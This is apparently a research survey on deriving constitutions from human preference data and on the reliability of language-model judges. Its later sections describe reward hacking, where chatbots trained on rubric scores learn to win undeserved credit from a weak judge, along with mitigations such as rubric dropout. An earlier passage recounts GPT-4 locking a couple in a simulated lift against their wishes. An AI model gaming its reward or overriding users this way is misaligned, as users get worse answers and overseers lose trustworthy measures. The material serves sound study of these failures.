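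A more nuanced constitution doesn't necessarily predict preferences better. Clifford and colleagues found that the refined principles of ICAI+ barely improved the language-model judge. Democratic ICAI is reported to outperform other prompting and principle-based methods, but it's unclear how close it comes to the 78% that trained reward models reach on LitBench.

### Do the personas really disagree?

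Democratic ICAI can gain from debate only if the personas contribute different reasons. Simulated personas influence what a model argues. Liu et al. (2025) had models debate 131 moral dilemmas about relationships, using personas that varied in age, gender, country, class, ideology and personality. The personas changed both the opening positions and the outcomes, with ideology and personality having the strongest influence. Some kinds of persona were also more persuasive than others.

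This is encouraging if the goal is a variety of reasons, but it means that the choice of personas could affect the constitution. If the fiction writer's arguments usually prevail, principles about craft may displace principles about jokes, regardless of what readers preferred. Testing against labels can't fix this, because it removes bad principles without adding good ones that the debate missed. Repeating the extraction with different personas would show how much the choice matters.

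Differences can also disappear during the discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *The Deliberative Illusion* that models lose facts and their positions become more alike as they deliberate. They warn against treating consensus as a sign that a discussion went well. For extracting principles, consensus may even be a disadvantage, since the aim is to collect competing reasons. A simple precaution is to record each persona's reasons before it sees the others' responses, and to keep those reasons as candidates even if the persona later changes its position.

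Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues find similar problems in debates on subjects such as policy and city planning, which often have no correct answer. Participants may agree because one of them dominated, because others were too eager to please, or because everyone settled too soon. Measures based only on the result, including majority votes and scores from a language-model judge, can miss all of these problems. The researchers' alternative also measures the process, including how much participants respond to one another and how unequal their influence is. It agreed more closely with human assessments of the debates than those measures did.

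### Approval from language models

Kingslin and colleagues also report that language models preferred the constitutions from Democratic ICAI. This is weaker evidence than approval from people, and neither kind of approval would show that a constitution predicts choices. Language models may favour a list because it is fluent and thorough, and a list drawn from a long debate is likely to be both.

Even people's ratings can depend on the question. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, people strongly preferred one full constitution, but that preference disappeared when they rated the principles individually. Factuality mattered to people choosing between the full lists but ranked only tenth among the 20 separate principles.

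## Does the constitution itself determine the verdict?

Two people can approve of the same constitution but expect different verdicts from it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot at what temperature water boils. Response A is "100°C." Response B is "100°C at sea level, but less higher up, for example about 93°C at 2,000 metres." The constitution has two principles, one favouring the more accurate response and one the briefer. On the most natural reading, accuracy favours B and brevity favours A.

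The list doesn't specify which principle takes precedence, so executors that all follow the constitution can reach different verdicts. Majority vote produces a tie, and the program's tie-breaking rule then picks A. Priority vote picks B if accuracy has the better record in the training data, and A if brevity does. A language model that reads both principles could pick either response, perhaps depending on whether the user seems to be writing a pub quiz or cooking pasta at high altitude.

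It's also unclear when the accuracy principle applies. Response A is correct for most people, so an annotator model could label both responses accurate and return "not applicable". Only the brevity principle would then apply, and A would win without any conflict. If the two responses were equally accurate and equally short but one was friendlier, neither principle would apply, and the executor would have to choose on some other basis.

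Because of gaps like these, Clifford and colleagues argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had already distinguished comparisons where the principles agree from those where they conflict or don't favour either response. When the principles don't agree, whoever supplies the label has to use discretion. In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer lists alarming diseases and sends the user to a doctor, another recommends a doctor in reassuring terms, and a third says the user is healthy and needs sleep. Accuracy, referral to experts and reducing anxiety are all reasonable principles, but the best answer depends on how someone ranks them, and an ordinary constitution assigns no weights to its principles. Buyl and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin,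 who held that a rule either applies or doesn't, whereas people have to weigh principles against one another.

A written ranking would settle some conflicts between principles, but the judge would still have to interpret them. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 operate an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which rank preventing harm to humans above obeying them. They told it that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus and that a couple wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 locked the couple in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there could do more harm than good. Preventing harm ranked highest both times, but the verdict changed with GPT-4's view of what would cause more harm.

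The refined principles of ICAI+ are meant to resolve some conflicts within their own wording. In one AlpacaEval constitution, five of the first ten contain an "unless" or an "except". One favours the most correct and complete essential information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". In the boiling-water example, somebody still has to decide whether the note about altitude is essential information or excessive detail.

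### One constitution, several executors

To measure how much the executor matters, Clifford and colleagues kept each constitution fixed and counted how often different executors gave the same verdict on the test comparisons. The table gives averages over their 18 runs, with margins of error between 3 and 6 points:

| Executors | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
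| Language model and priority vote | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Language model and boosted trees | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Language model and single decision tree | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Majority vote and priority vote | 83.4% | 85.7% |

Differences in accuracy explain little of this disagreement. With ICAI principles, the language-model judge was 3.8 points more accurate than majority vote, so the two could have disagreed on as few as 3.8% of comparisons, but they disagreed on 26.6%. With ICAI+ principles, they disagreed on 21.6% even though their accuracy was almost equal, so each must have been right in about half of those cases.

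Differences in how the executors combine principles may not explain all of the disagreement. The language-model judge gets a different prompt from the annotator model, so it may understand a principle differently, and its answers may vary from one run to the next. Majority vote and priority vote use the same recorded votes, so their verdicts can differ only because they combine those votes differently. Switching between them changed 17% of the verdicts with ICAI principles and 14% with ICAI+ principles.

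### One principle, several models

The votes depend on which model casts them. Clifford and colleagues sampled ten ICAI principles and ten ICAI+ principles from each of their six discoverers, and had all six models vote on them. They first checked whether two models agreed that a principle applied to a comparison and, where they did, whether their votes favoured the same response.

| Who casts the votes | Agree on whether the principle applies | Agree on which response it favours |
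|---|---|---|
| Different models, ICAI principles | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| Different models, ICAI+ principles | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| One model, repeated | 87.0% | 80.5% |

(The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0% as the figure for ICAI principles, but its tables show that this belongs to ICAI+.)

The last row controls for noise. A single model contradicts its own earlier vote about 19.5% of the time, so two models can vote differently without understanding a principle differently. With ICAI principles, different models disagree about 28% of the time, only about 8 points more. Clifford and colleagues describe the portion due to real differences between models as substantial, and the gap is larger than the margins of error, but it accounts for less than a third of the total disagreement.

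The amount of noise is surprising because every model ran at a temperature of zero, which should normally produce the same answer each time. Models hosted on a provider's servers can still vary slightly at that setting. The voting prompt also includes an instruction to be decisive, so a small variation could reverse a vote when two responses satisfy a principle about equally well.

The choice of model also affects the verdict. GPT-5.4-nano agreed with each of the other models only about 66% of the time, with either set of principles. The other five agreed with one another 75% of the time on ICAI principles and 77% on ICAI+ principles. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed 81% of the time on ICAI+ principles, about as often as a single model agrees with itself when run again, although the margin of error for a single pair is around 11 points.

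Refinement seems to have slightly reduced agreement on whether a principle applies. Clifford and colleagues attribute this largely to GPT-5.4-nano, which may have handled the more complex wording poorly. But chance agreement is higher for narrow principles, because two models can agree by answering "not applicable" nearly every time. ICAI principles apply to 17% of comparisons on average, and two models answering independently at that rate would agree 72% of the time. For ICAI+ principles, which apply to 50% on average, they would agree half the time. So if the sampled principles applied about as often as average, agreement on the refined ones was further above chance.

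A constitution can still be useful to a model that didn't write it. The constitution GPT-4o extracted from reversed labels also improved the accuracy of two Claude models. Findeis and colleagues took this as a sign that the constitution captured fairly general concepts.

### Different constitutions, equal accuracy

Two constitutions can predict choices equally well while suggesting different reasons for them. Clifford and colleagues had DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o-mini each extract a constitution from PRISM with ICAI and then judge the same 400 test comparisons. DeepSeek matched 65.7% of the labels and GPT-4o-mini matched 66.0%, a difference of one comparison. The researchers chose this example because the scores were close.

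DeepSeek's first ten principles include expressing understanding of the user's concern, focusing on relationships and fully embodying a character's traits. GPT-4o-mini's include inviting the user to say more, giving more detailed cleaning steps and offering practical advice on cash flow. A reader might conclude from the first list alone that PRISM's participants valued empathy, and from the second alone that they valued practical help.

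The scores can't show which conclusion is right. If a user is worried about money, the response that shows more understanding may also contain the better advice, so both principles would select it. The two judges may also be right about different comparisons. Two judges that each match 66% of the labels could disagree on as many as 68% of the comparisons, if they were never wrong about the same one.

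The two models may also have relied more on their own judgment than on their constitutions, since a principle about something as narrow as cash flow applies to few conversations. Majority vote can't bypass the constitution in this way. It matched 65.2% of the labels with DeepSeek's constitution and votes, but 60.8% with GPT-4o-mini's. The gap could be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 5 or 6 points, but it is a reason to doubt that the two constitutions are equally informative.

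Findeis and colleagues compare this problem to the Rashomon effect, statistician Leo Breiman's name for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. They are especially concerned about constitutions meant to explain the preferences of demographic groups, because someone could choose whichever explanation supports a prejudice. Their software displays a warning about misinterpretation with every constitution it produces.

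Researchers would need to collect new choices to find out what influenced the raters. For example, they could add a sympathetic opening to one response, leave its advice unchanged, and see whether people choose it more often.

### Disagreement about published rules

Extracted principles are often clumsy, so careful drafting by people might help. OpenAI's Model Spec is a detailed public document about how the company's models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) used language models to generate more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs.

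Zhang and colleagues gave the full Model Spec to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had each model check whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%.

These rates average 72%, but models that flagged responses at random would also agree fairly often. With an average flag rate of 40%, chance agreement is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$. A measure called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

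$$\kappa = \frac{0.72-0.52}{1-0.52} \approx 0.42$$

In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that avoided evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The response left out those two subjects and outlined many others. It passed o3's check because it contained no scientific falsehoods, but Claude counted the omission as a factual inaccuracy. The same disagreement could arise over whether "100°C" is an accurate answer.

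Claude was sometimes the more lenient judge. It accepted a simplified example of how a bank might assess a loan, while o3 objected that the response had no disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues report that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the principles rather than oversights. But they don't report how often a model disagrees with itself when it judges the same response again, so it's hard to tell how much of the disagreement is noise. They also designed their requests to be difficult, so the models would probably agree more often about everyday conversations.

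Some principles in the Model Spec also conflict. Zhang and colleagues describe requests where answering could break the safety rules and refusing could break the principle of assuming the user's best intentions. On 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, all five OpenAI models they tested failed the compliance check. The figure was 5.1% for requests where the models' answers differed most. If very different answers all fail, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together, or the judges may be applying them too strictly.

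In other cases, very different answers all passed the compliance check. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. A judge choosing between two such answers would have to rely on something other than compliance.

Better instructions and wording can reduce disagreement. In a study by He and colleagues, five open models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The adaptation may have contributed to the disagreement. The original principles are used to choose which of two responses better supports values such as freedom and equality, while the adapted rules require every response to support them,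 which is hard to judge for a response such as a bread recipe.

One remedy was to tell all the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its exact words or broadly by its purpose. He et al. adapted 12 such instructions from principles that courts use to interpret laws. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. The benefit varied by rule, and for some rules only a few of the instructions reduced disagreement.

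He and colleagues also tried rewriting rules. One model judged each conversation under all 12 reading instructions, and another model revised the rule to make the verdicts more consistent. They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share $p$ of the verdicts are that the response complies, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of the 12 verdicts on a conversation is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. The rule "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" had an average entropy of 0.413 on 5,000 new conversations, about the same as if one verdict differed in every conversation. The revised rule, which requires responses to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm, had an average entropy of 0.033, equivalent to one differing verdict in about 8% of conversations.

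This is a large improvement, but all 12 verdicts came from the same model, so it doesn't show that different models would agree about the new wording. He and colleagues also tested each rule separately, so conflicts between rules remain unresolved.

Rewriting a rule can also change what it requires. One original rule required responses to oppose torture and slavery, while the revision only forbids responses that promote or condone them, so the bread recipe now clearly complies. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions didn't think the selected versions had changed substantially in meaning.

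### Fixed rules or room for judgment?

Making the decision rule explicit need not reduce accuracy much. With ICAI+ principles, majority vote came within about a point of the language-model judge. If a developer publishes the votes and the rule for combining them, anyone can check the result or try a different rule. The votes remain uncertain, because a different model would often reverse them. Clifford and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the discoverer, the annotator model and the executor along with the constitution.

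Comparing two executors can also identify less trustworthy verdicts. The average figures for ICAI+ imply that the language-model judge and majority vote are right about 69% of the time when they agree. They disagree on about 22% of comparisons, and in those cases neither is right much more than half the time. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging unstable cases like these so that people can inspect them or revise the principles before anyone uses the labels for training.

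There are also good reasons to give a judge some freedom. He et al. point out that lawmakers sometimes leave wording open because they can't foresee every situation. A judge that reads the whole prompt could prefer "100°C" for the pub quiz and the longer answer for the cook in the mountains. A fixed ranking of accuracy and brevity would probably get one of them wrong.

In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) doubts that adding more principles can remove the need for such judgment, since someone must still decide which ones take precedence. He proposes recording why one principle overrode another, as a court publishes its reasons, so that others can review the decision.

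However, a model may consistently favour one side when a constitution leaves room for interpretation. Bignotti and Camassa (2024), in *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions*, had GPT-4 argue its own position on the issues in 17 Italian Constitutional Court rulings on subjects such as assisted reproduction and end-of-life care. Its arguments were usually closest to those of the applicants, who were challenging existing law, and it often overlooked competing values. The applicants, the State and the Court all interpreted the same constitution, so the text alone can't explain why GPT-4 favoured the applicants.

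## What errors come from the judge model and from the labels?

A language model can misapply even a principle that leaves very little to interpret, such as "Select the response with fewer spelling mistakes". It may miss a mistake or favour whichever response it reads first. A judge that predicts its raters' choices perfectly can still be a poor guide if the raters were careless or unlike the people who will use the chatbot.

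### Preference for a position

A judge that has to answer "A" or "B" gives the letter to which it assigns the higher probability. The probabilities depend on both the content and the order of the two responses, and when the content has little effect on them, the order can decide the verdict.

Chen and colleagues measured this with LongJudgeBench, their collection of long documents with human judgments. They showed each judge 263 pairs of creative texts in both orders and counted how often it contradicted itself by choosing the same position twice. The calculation shown earlier for swapped responses then gives its accuracy on the pairs where it was consistent:

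| Judge | Contradicted itself | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 51% | 55% (31 of 56) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 58% | 72% (72 of 100) |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 21% | 64% | 68% (140 of 207) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 11% | 56% | 57% (133 of 235) |

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Kimi rarely contradicted itself, but its consistent verdicts were only a little better than guesses. DeepSeek contradicted itself on most pairs and was right on 72% of the other 100 (with a margin of error of about 9 points). On 90 pairs of clinical reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 50 and matched the human preference on just 12 of the other 40, so sensitivity to order doesn't explain all its errors. Reasoning before the verdict didn't make Qwen3-32B more consistent. It contradicted itself on 16% of the creative pairs without reasoning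 and 21% with it, and on the clinical reviews the figure rose from 21% to 38%.

The usual remedy is to show the judge the two responses in both orders and accept its verdict only if the answers agree. This removes the bias but leaves many comparisons with no verdict, 62% of them for DeepSeek. An annotator model that votes on principles needs the same precaution. If it votes on ten principles in one prompt, it reads the responses in the same order for all ten, and a preference for the first response could push every vote toward it. Swapping A and B afterwards and reversing the recorded votes, as Clifford and colleagues did for their decision trees, can't correct this, because the model read the responses in only one order.

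### Length and style

A long, well-organised answer gives a judge something to cite under almost any criterion. A judge can also notice that a text covers a subject more easily than it can check whether the text answers the question. In one LongJudgeBench case, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field acting on a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and covered field simulation in general, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In another case, the user asked about a new streaming protocol, and the answer was 14,000 tokens about a different protocol with a similar name. The same judge gave it 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

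These are two chosen cases, so they show how the error happens but not how common it is. Chen and colleagues also split each dataset by length and tested four of the stronger judges. Accuracy generally fell as documents got longer on three of the six datasets, with no such pattern on the other three. This test measures how hard long documents are to judge, not whether judges prefer them.

Researchers often balance the test set for length, as Fein and colleagues did for LitBench, but a judge may still favour longer texts when used elsewhere. They can also give the judge reference material, such as an expert's answer, or written criteria. Averaged over eight judge configurations in LongJudgeBench, references raised accuracy from 53% to 59%, and written criteria raised it to 56%. (The figure for references excludes creative writing, which has no suitable references.) About three quarters of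 the benefit from references came from one task, checking whether a final answer is correct, where accuracy rose from 55% to 82%. On one collection of research reports, references raised accuracy from 55% to 63%.

The best of the 32 combinations of judge and setting averaged 67%, and the mean was 56%. Chen and colleagues describe this as only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The comparison is a bit harsh, because they count a verdict as wrong if the documents exceed the model's input limit, the model refuses to judge, or it declares a tie where people had a preference. A company using these judges would face the same failures, but they are easier to detect than a confident wrong verdict.

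### Preference for particular writers

Researchers have long suspected that language models favour text like their own. The proposed explanation is that a model assigns such text a higher probability, which may raise its quality rating. A judge may also favour another model's style.

Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, looked for preferences of this kind in marketing. They asked 678 people who work in the field to choose between ideas from 16 language models for 100 brands, which gave 11,012 comparisons. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if a judge's two choices contradicted each other. Each of the three judges used three prompts on three tasks, which gave 27 rankings of the 16 models to compare with the human ranking.

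The rank correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With 16 models, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be unlikely to be due to chance, and only five of the 27 did. Bhat and colleagues conclude that such judges can't replace experts and are at most a coarse filter.

The human rankings probably account for some of the disagreement. The marketers saw little difference between the models, and the best would beat the worst only about 61% of the time. If the votes were spread evenly, each model had about 460 per task. With that many votes, chance alone would produce a gap between the top and bottom models roughly as large as the gaps reported for individual tasks. Even an excellent judge would therefore have scored well below 1. The study gives stronger evidence that the judges and marketers ranked the models differently than it gives about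 which of them ranked the models well.

All three judges often placed OpenAI's o3 near the top, while human voters placed it near the middle. Bhat and colleagues connect this with a judging prompt that rewarded a single clear idea in a confident tone. Gemini also rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B comparatively highly. Neither case looks like self-preference, since the Anthropic and Google judges also ranked o3 highly, and Google didn't make Llama.

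To isolate self-preference, researchers would need to measure how much a judge overrates its own text compared with human ratings, and then check how much other judges overrate the same text. Rank correlations don't measure this. The usual remedy is to use several judges from different companies, which should dilute any one model's preference for its own text. It doesn't remove preferences that the judges share, and here models from three companies agreed on o3.

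### One constitution for people who disagree

Suppose three people rate advice about houseplants. Ann likes short answers and Latin names but dislikes jokes. Ben likes short answers and jokes but finds Latin names pretentious. Carla likes jokes and Latin names but prefers long answers. Two of the three like short answers, two like jokes and two like Latin names, so a constitution extracted from their pooled choices could easily contain all three principles, even though no rater agrees with all of them.

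One alternative is to predict each person separately. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained raters, who could choose response A, response B or neither. Each rater then watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers put one to eight of a rater's past judgments in a language model's prompt, with or without the explanations, and had the model predict that rater's other choices.

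The largest improvement over the same model without any examples was 9.9 percentage points, from 48.2% to 58.1%. This was Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging harmlessness, with eight examples and the rater's explanations. For helpfulness, the same setup gained 5.8 points. The averages over all four models and every number of examples are more modest, and they show where the gains came from:

| Information about the rater | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
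|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past choices and a log of clicks and reading times | 45.7% | 49.2% |

Most of the gain for helpfulness came from the explanations, but most of the gain for harmlessness came from the choices alone. Logs of how raters used the screen were easy to collect, but using them made predictions worse than using past choices alone. Examples from the person whose choices were being predicted worked better than examples from someone else, by about 3 points for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, so the model was learning something about the individual.

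The model learned little about individual raters. When a rater disagreed with the majority, it predicted the rater's label 36% or 37% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess among three options. The method also didn't significantly beat a rule that always predicts each person's most common answer. He, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the signal about individuals is modest. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might extract more from the same explanations.

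Their raters chose "neither" in 44% of the harmlessness comparisons and 31% of the helpfulness ones. Most datasets used to extract constitutions only allow the labels A and B. If raters with no preference have to pick one anyway, the discoverer will be fitting principles to choices made for no reason.

### Raters who are unlike the public

Raters can agree with one another and still not represent the population. Suppose that 80% of raters are under 40, compared with half of the population, and that a principle favouring informal answers matches 70% of the younger raters' choices and 40% of the older raters' choices. If everyone judges the same number of comparisons, the principle's accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 64\%$. Weighting the two age groups equally, to match the population, lowers it to 55%, which would make the principle weak.

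Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to correct such imbalances when training chatbots directly on human choices. Sortition means selecting people by lot, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies. The researchers used a lottery that picks 145 of PRISM's 1,394 raters while meeting quotas for seven characteristics of US adults, including age, education and religion.

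They tested two ways of using it. A "hard panel" trains the chatbot only on the choices of one group of 145 drawn by the lottery. A "soft panel" keeps everyone but weights each rater by $\pi_i$, the probability of being drawn. If $L_i$ is the average training penalty on rater $i$'s choices, and a panel has $k$ members, the expected penalty for a hard panel is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

which is exactly the soft panel's penalty. Soft weighting therefore amounts to averaging over all the panels the lottery might have drawn.

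Sana and colleagues tested the chatbots against an independent standard, a 75-clause constitution that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on for an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the chatbots' answers. With the largest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the hard panel's chatbot won 62% of comparisons against a chatbot whose training gave all raters equal weight. The soft panel's chatbot won 52%, which is above an even split by more than the 1.4-point margin of error.

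It's strange that the two differ so much, because if representativeness were the whole explanation, the soft panel should do about as well as a typical hard panel. The researchers drew only one hard panel, which may have done unusually well by chance. It also supplied a tenth of the data for the same number of training steps, so its chatbot was trained on each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. Sana and colleagues checked this by retraining the chatbot for fewer steps. The order of the results stayed the same, but the gaps shrank a little. The 52% is probably the safer estimate of what reweighting alone achieves.

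Quotas also can't guarantee that a panel represents people's values. Only 56 of the 145 raters on the "American" panel were in the United States. GPT-5.2 did all the ranking, so the study doesn't show that the public would rank the answers as closer to its constitution, only that one language model did.

### A faithful description can be a bad standard

Better sampling doesn't help if representative raters reward the wrong thing. Suppose people reading medical answers tend to prefer the one that sounds more certain. A discoverer may then propose "Select the response that states its conclusion with confidence", and the principle may match 70% of new choices. It describes the raters well, but a chatbot trained on it will learn to sound sure of things it doesn't know.

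Reconstruction accuracy is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell them apart. Deleting the principle would probably make the judge less accurate but a better standard. Somebody has to use grounds other than prediction to decide which principles to keep.

Some evidence suggests that surface features help predict labels. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then added four simple measurements of each response: its length, whether it refused, a toxicity score, and its similarity to the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best result rose from just under 0.74 to 0.84. Each feature had only a weak effect by itself, and the gain came largely from combining them. A refusal may be a good reason to prefer a response to a dangerous request,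 so a feature's predictive power can't show whether a standard should include it.

### Training a chatbot to please the judge

The errors described so far all occur when a judge compares texts that weren't written to score well with it. But during training, the chatbot keeps whatever habits earn a high score. Bai and colleagues saw an early case of this when their chatbot began adding stock reassurances. More recent experiments have measured the problem using rubrics written for individual prompts. A language model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

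Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded them in others. Three leading models from different companies, none of them used in the training, checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria for which the Qwen model had newly earned credit and counted how many all three checkers rejected.

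| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the chatbot's apparent improvement late in training came from learning to get undeserved credit. The judge's most common error, about a third of the total, was to pass answers that met only half of a two-part criterion. If a criterion required both the maximum dose of a medicine and advice on when to see a doctor, an answer with only the dose might pass. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

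A stronger judge couldn't correct faults in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare the medical chatbot trained under the stronger judge with the original model. The checkers preferred the trained chatbot on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained chatbot's answers scored about 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 2.9 points lower for conciseness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

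The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while under 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The checkers are language models too, and may have their own biases. But the usual bias towards long, thorough text would have favoured the trained chatbot, so their preference for the original is fairly convincing.

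### Changing the target during training

A chatbot can perfect a trick only if the trick keeps paying. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. An opening summary that always satisfies "well-organised" then earns nothing whenever that criterion is missing. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stricter judge of answers to separate test questions. The table gives the stricter judge's scores for their 8-billion-parameter model, at its best and averaged over the last third of training:

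| Criteria removed | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary training at its best point would have left the chatbot about ten points higher than continuing with dropout. But the training judge's score kept rising, so it couldn't be used to tell when to stop, and the stricter judge cost 20 times as much per token.

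Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that takes fewer resources. They have the chatbot write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks while the chatbot is learning to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the three checkers' score.

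Constitutions may be easier to exploit than these rubrics, because the same principles apply to every prompt and a trick that works on one prompt can work on all of them. Near-duplicate principles also make dropout less effective. If two principles both reward concrete examples and each is independently removed 50% of the time, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by removing similar criteria together.

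Another approach is to repair the criteria before training begins, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes. For the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, an obvious repair would be to give more weight to what an answer should avoid. But an extraction algorithm may not supply principles about what to avoid. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that negatively worded principles matched people's choices slightly less often than positive ones, so an algorithm that selects principles by accuracy would tend to leave them out.
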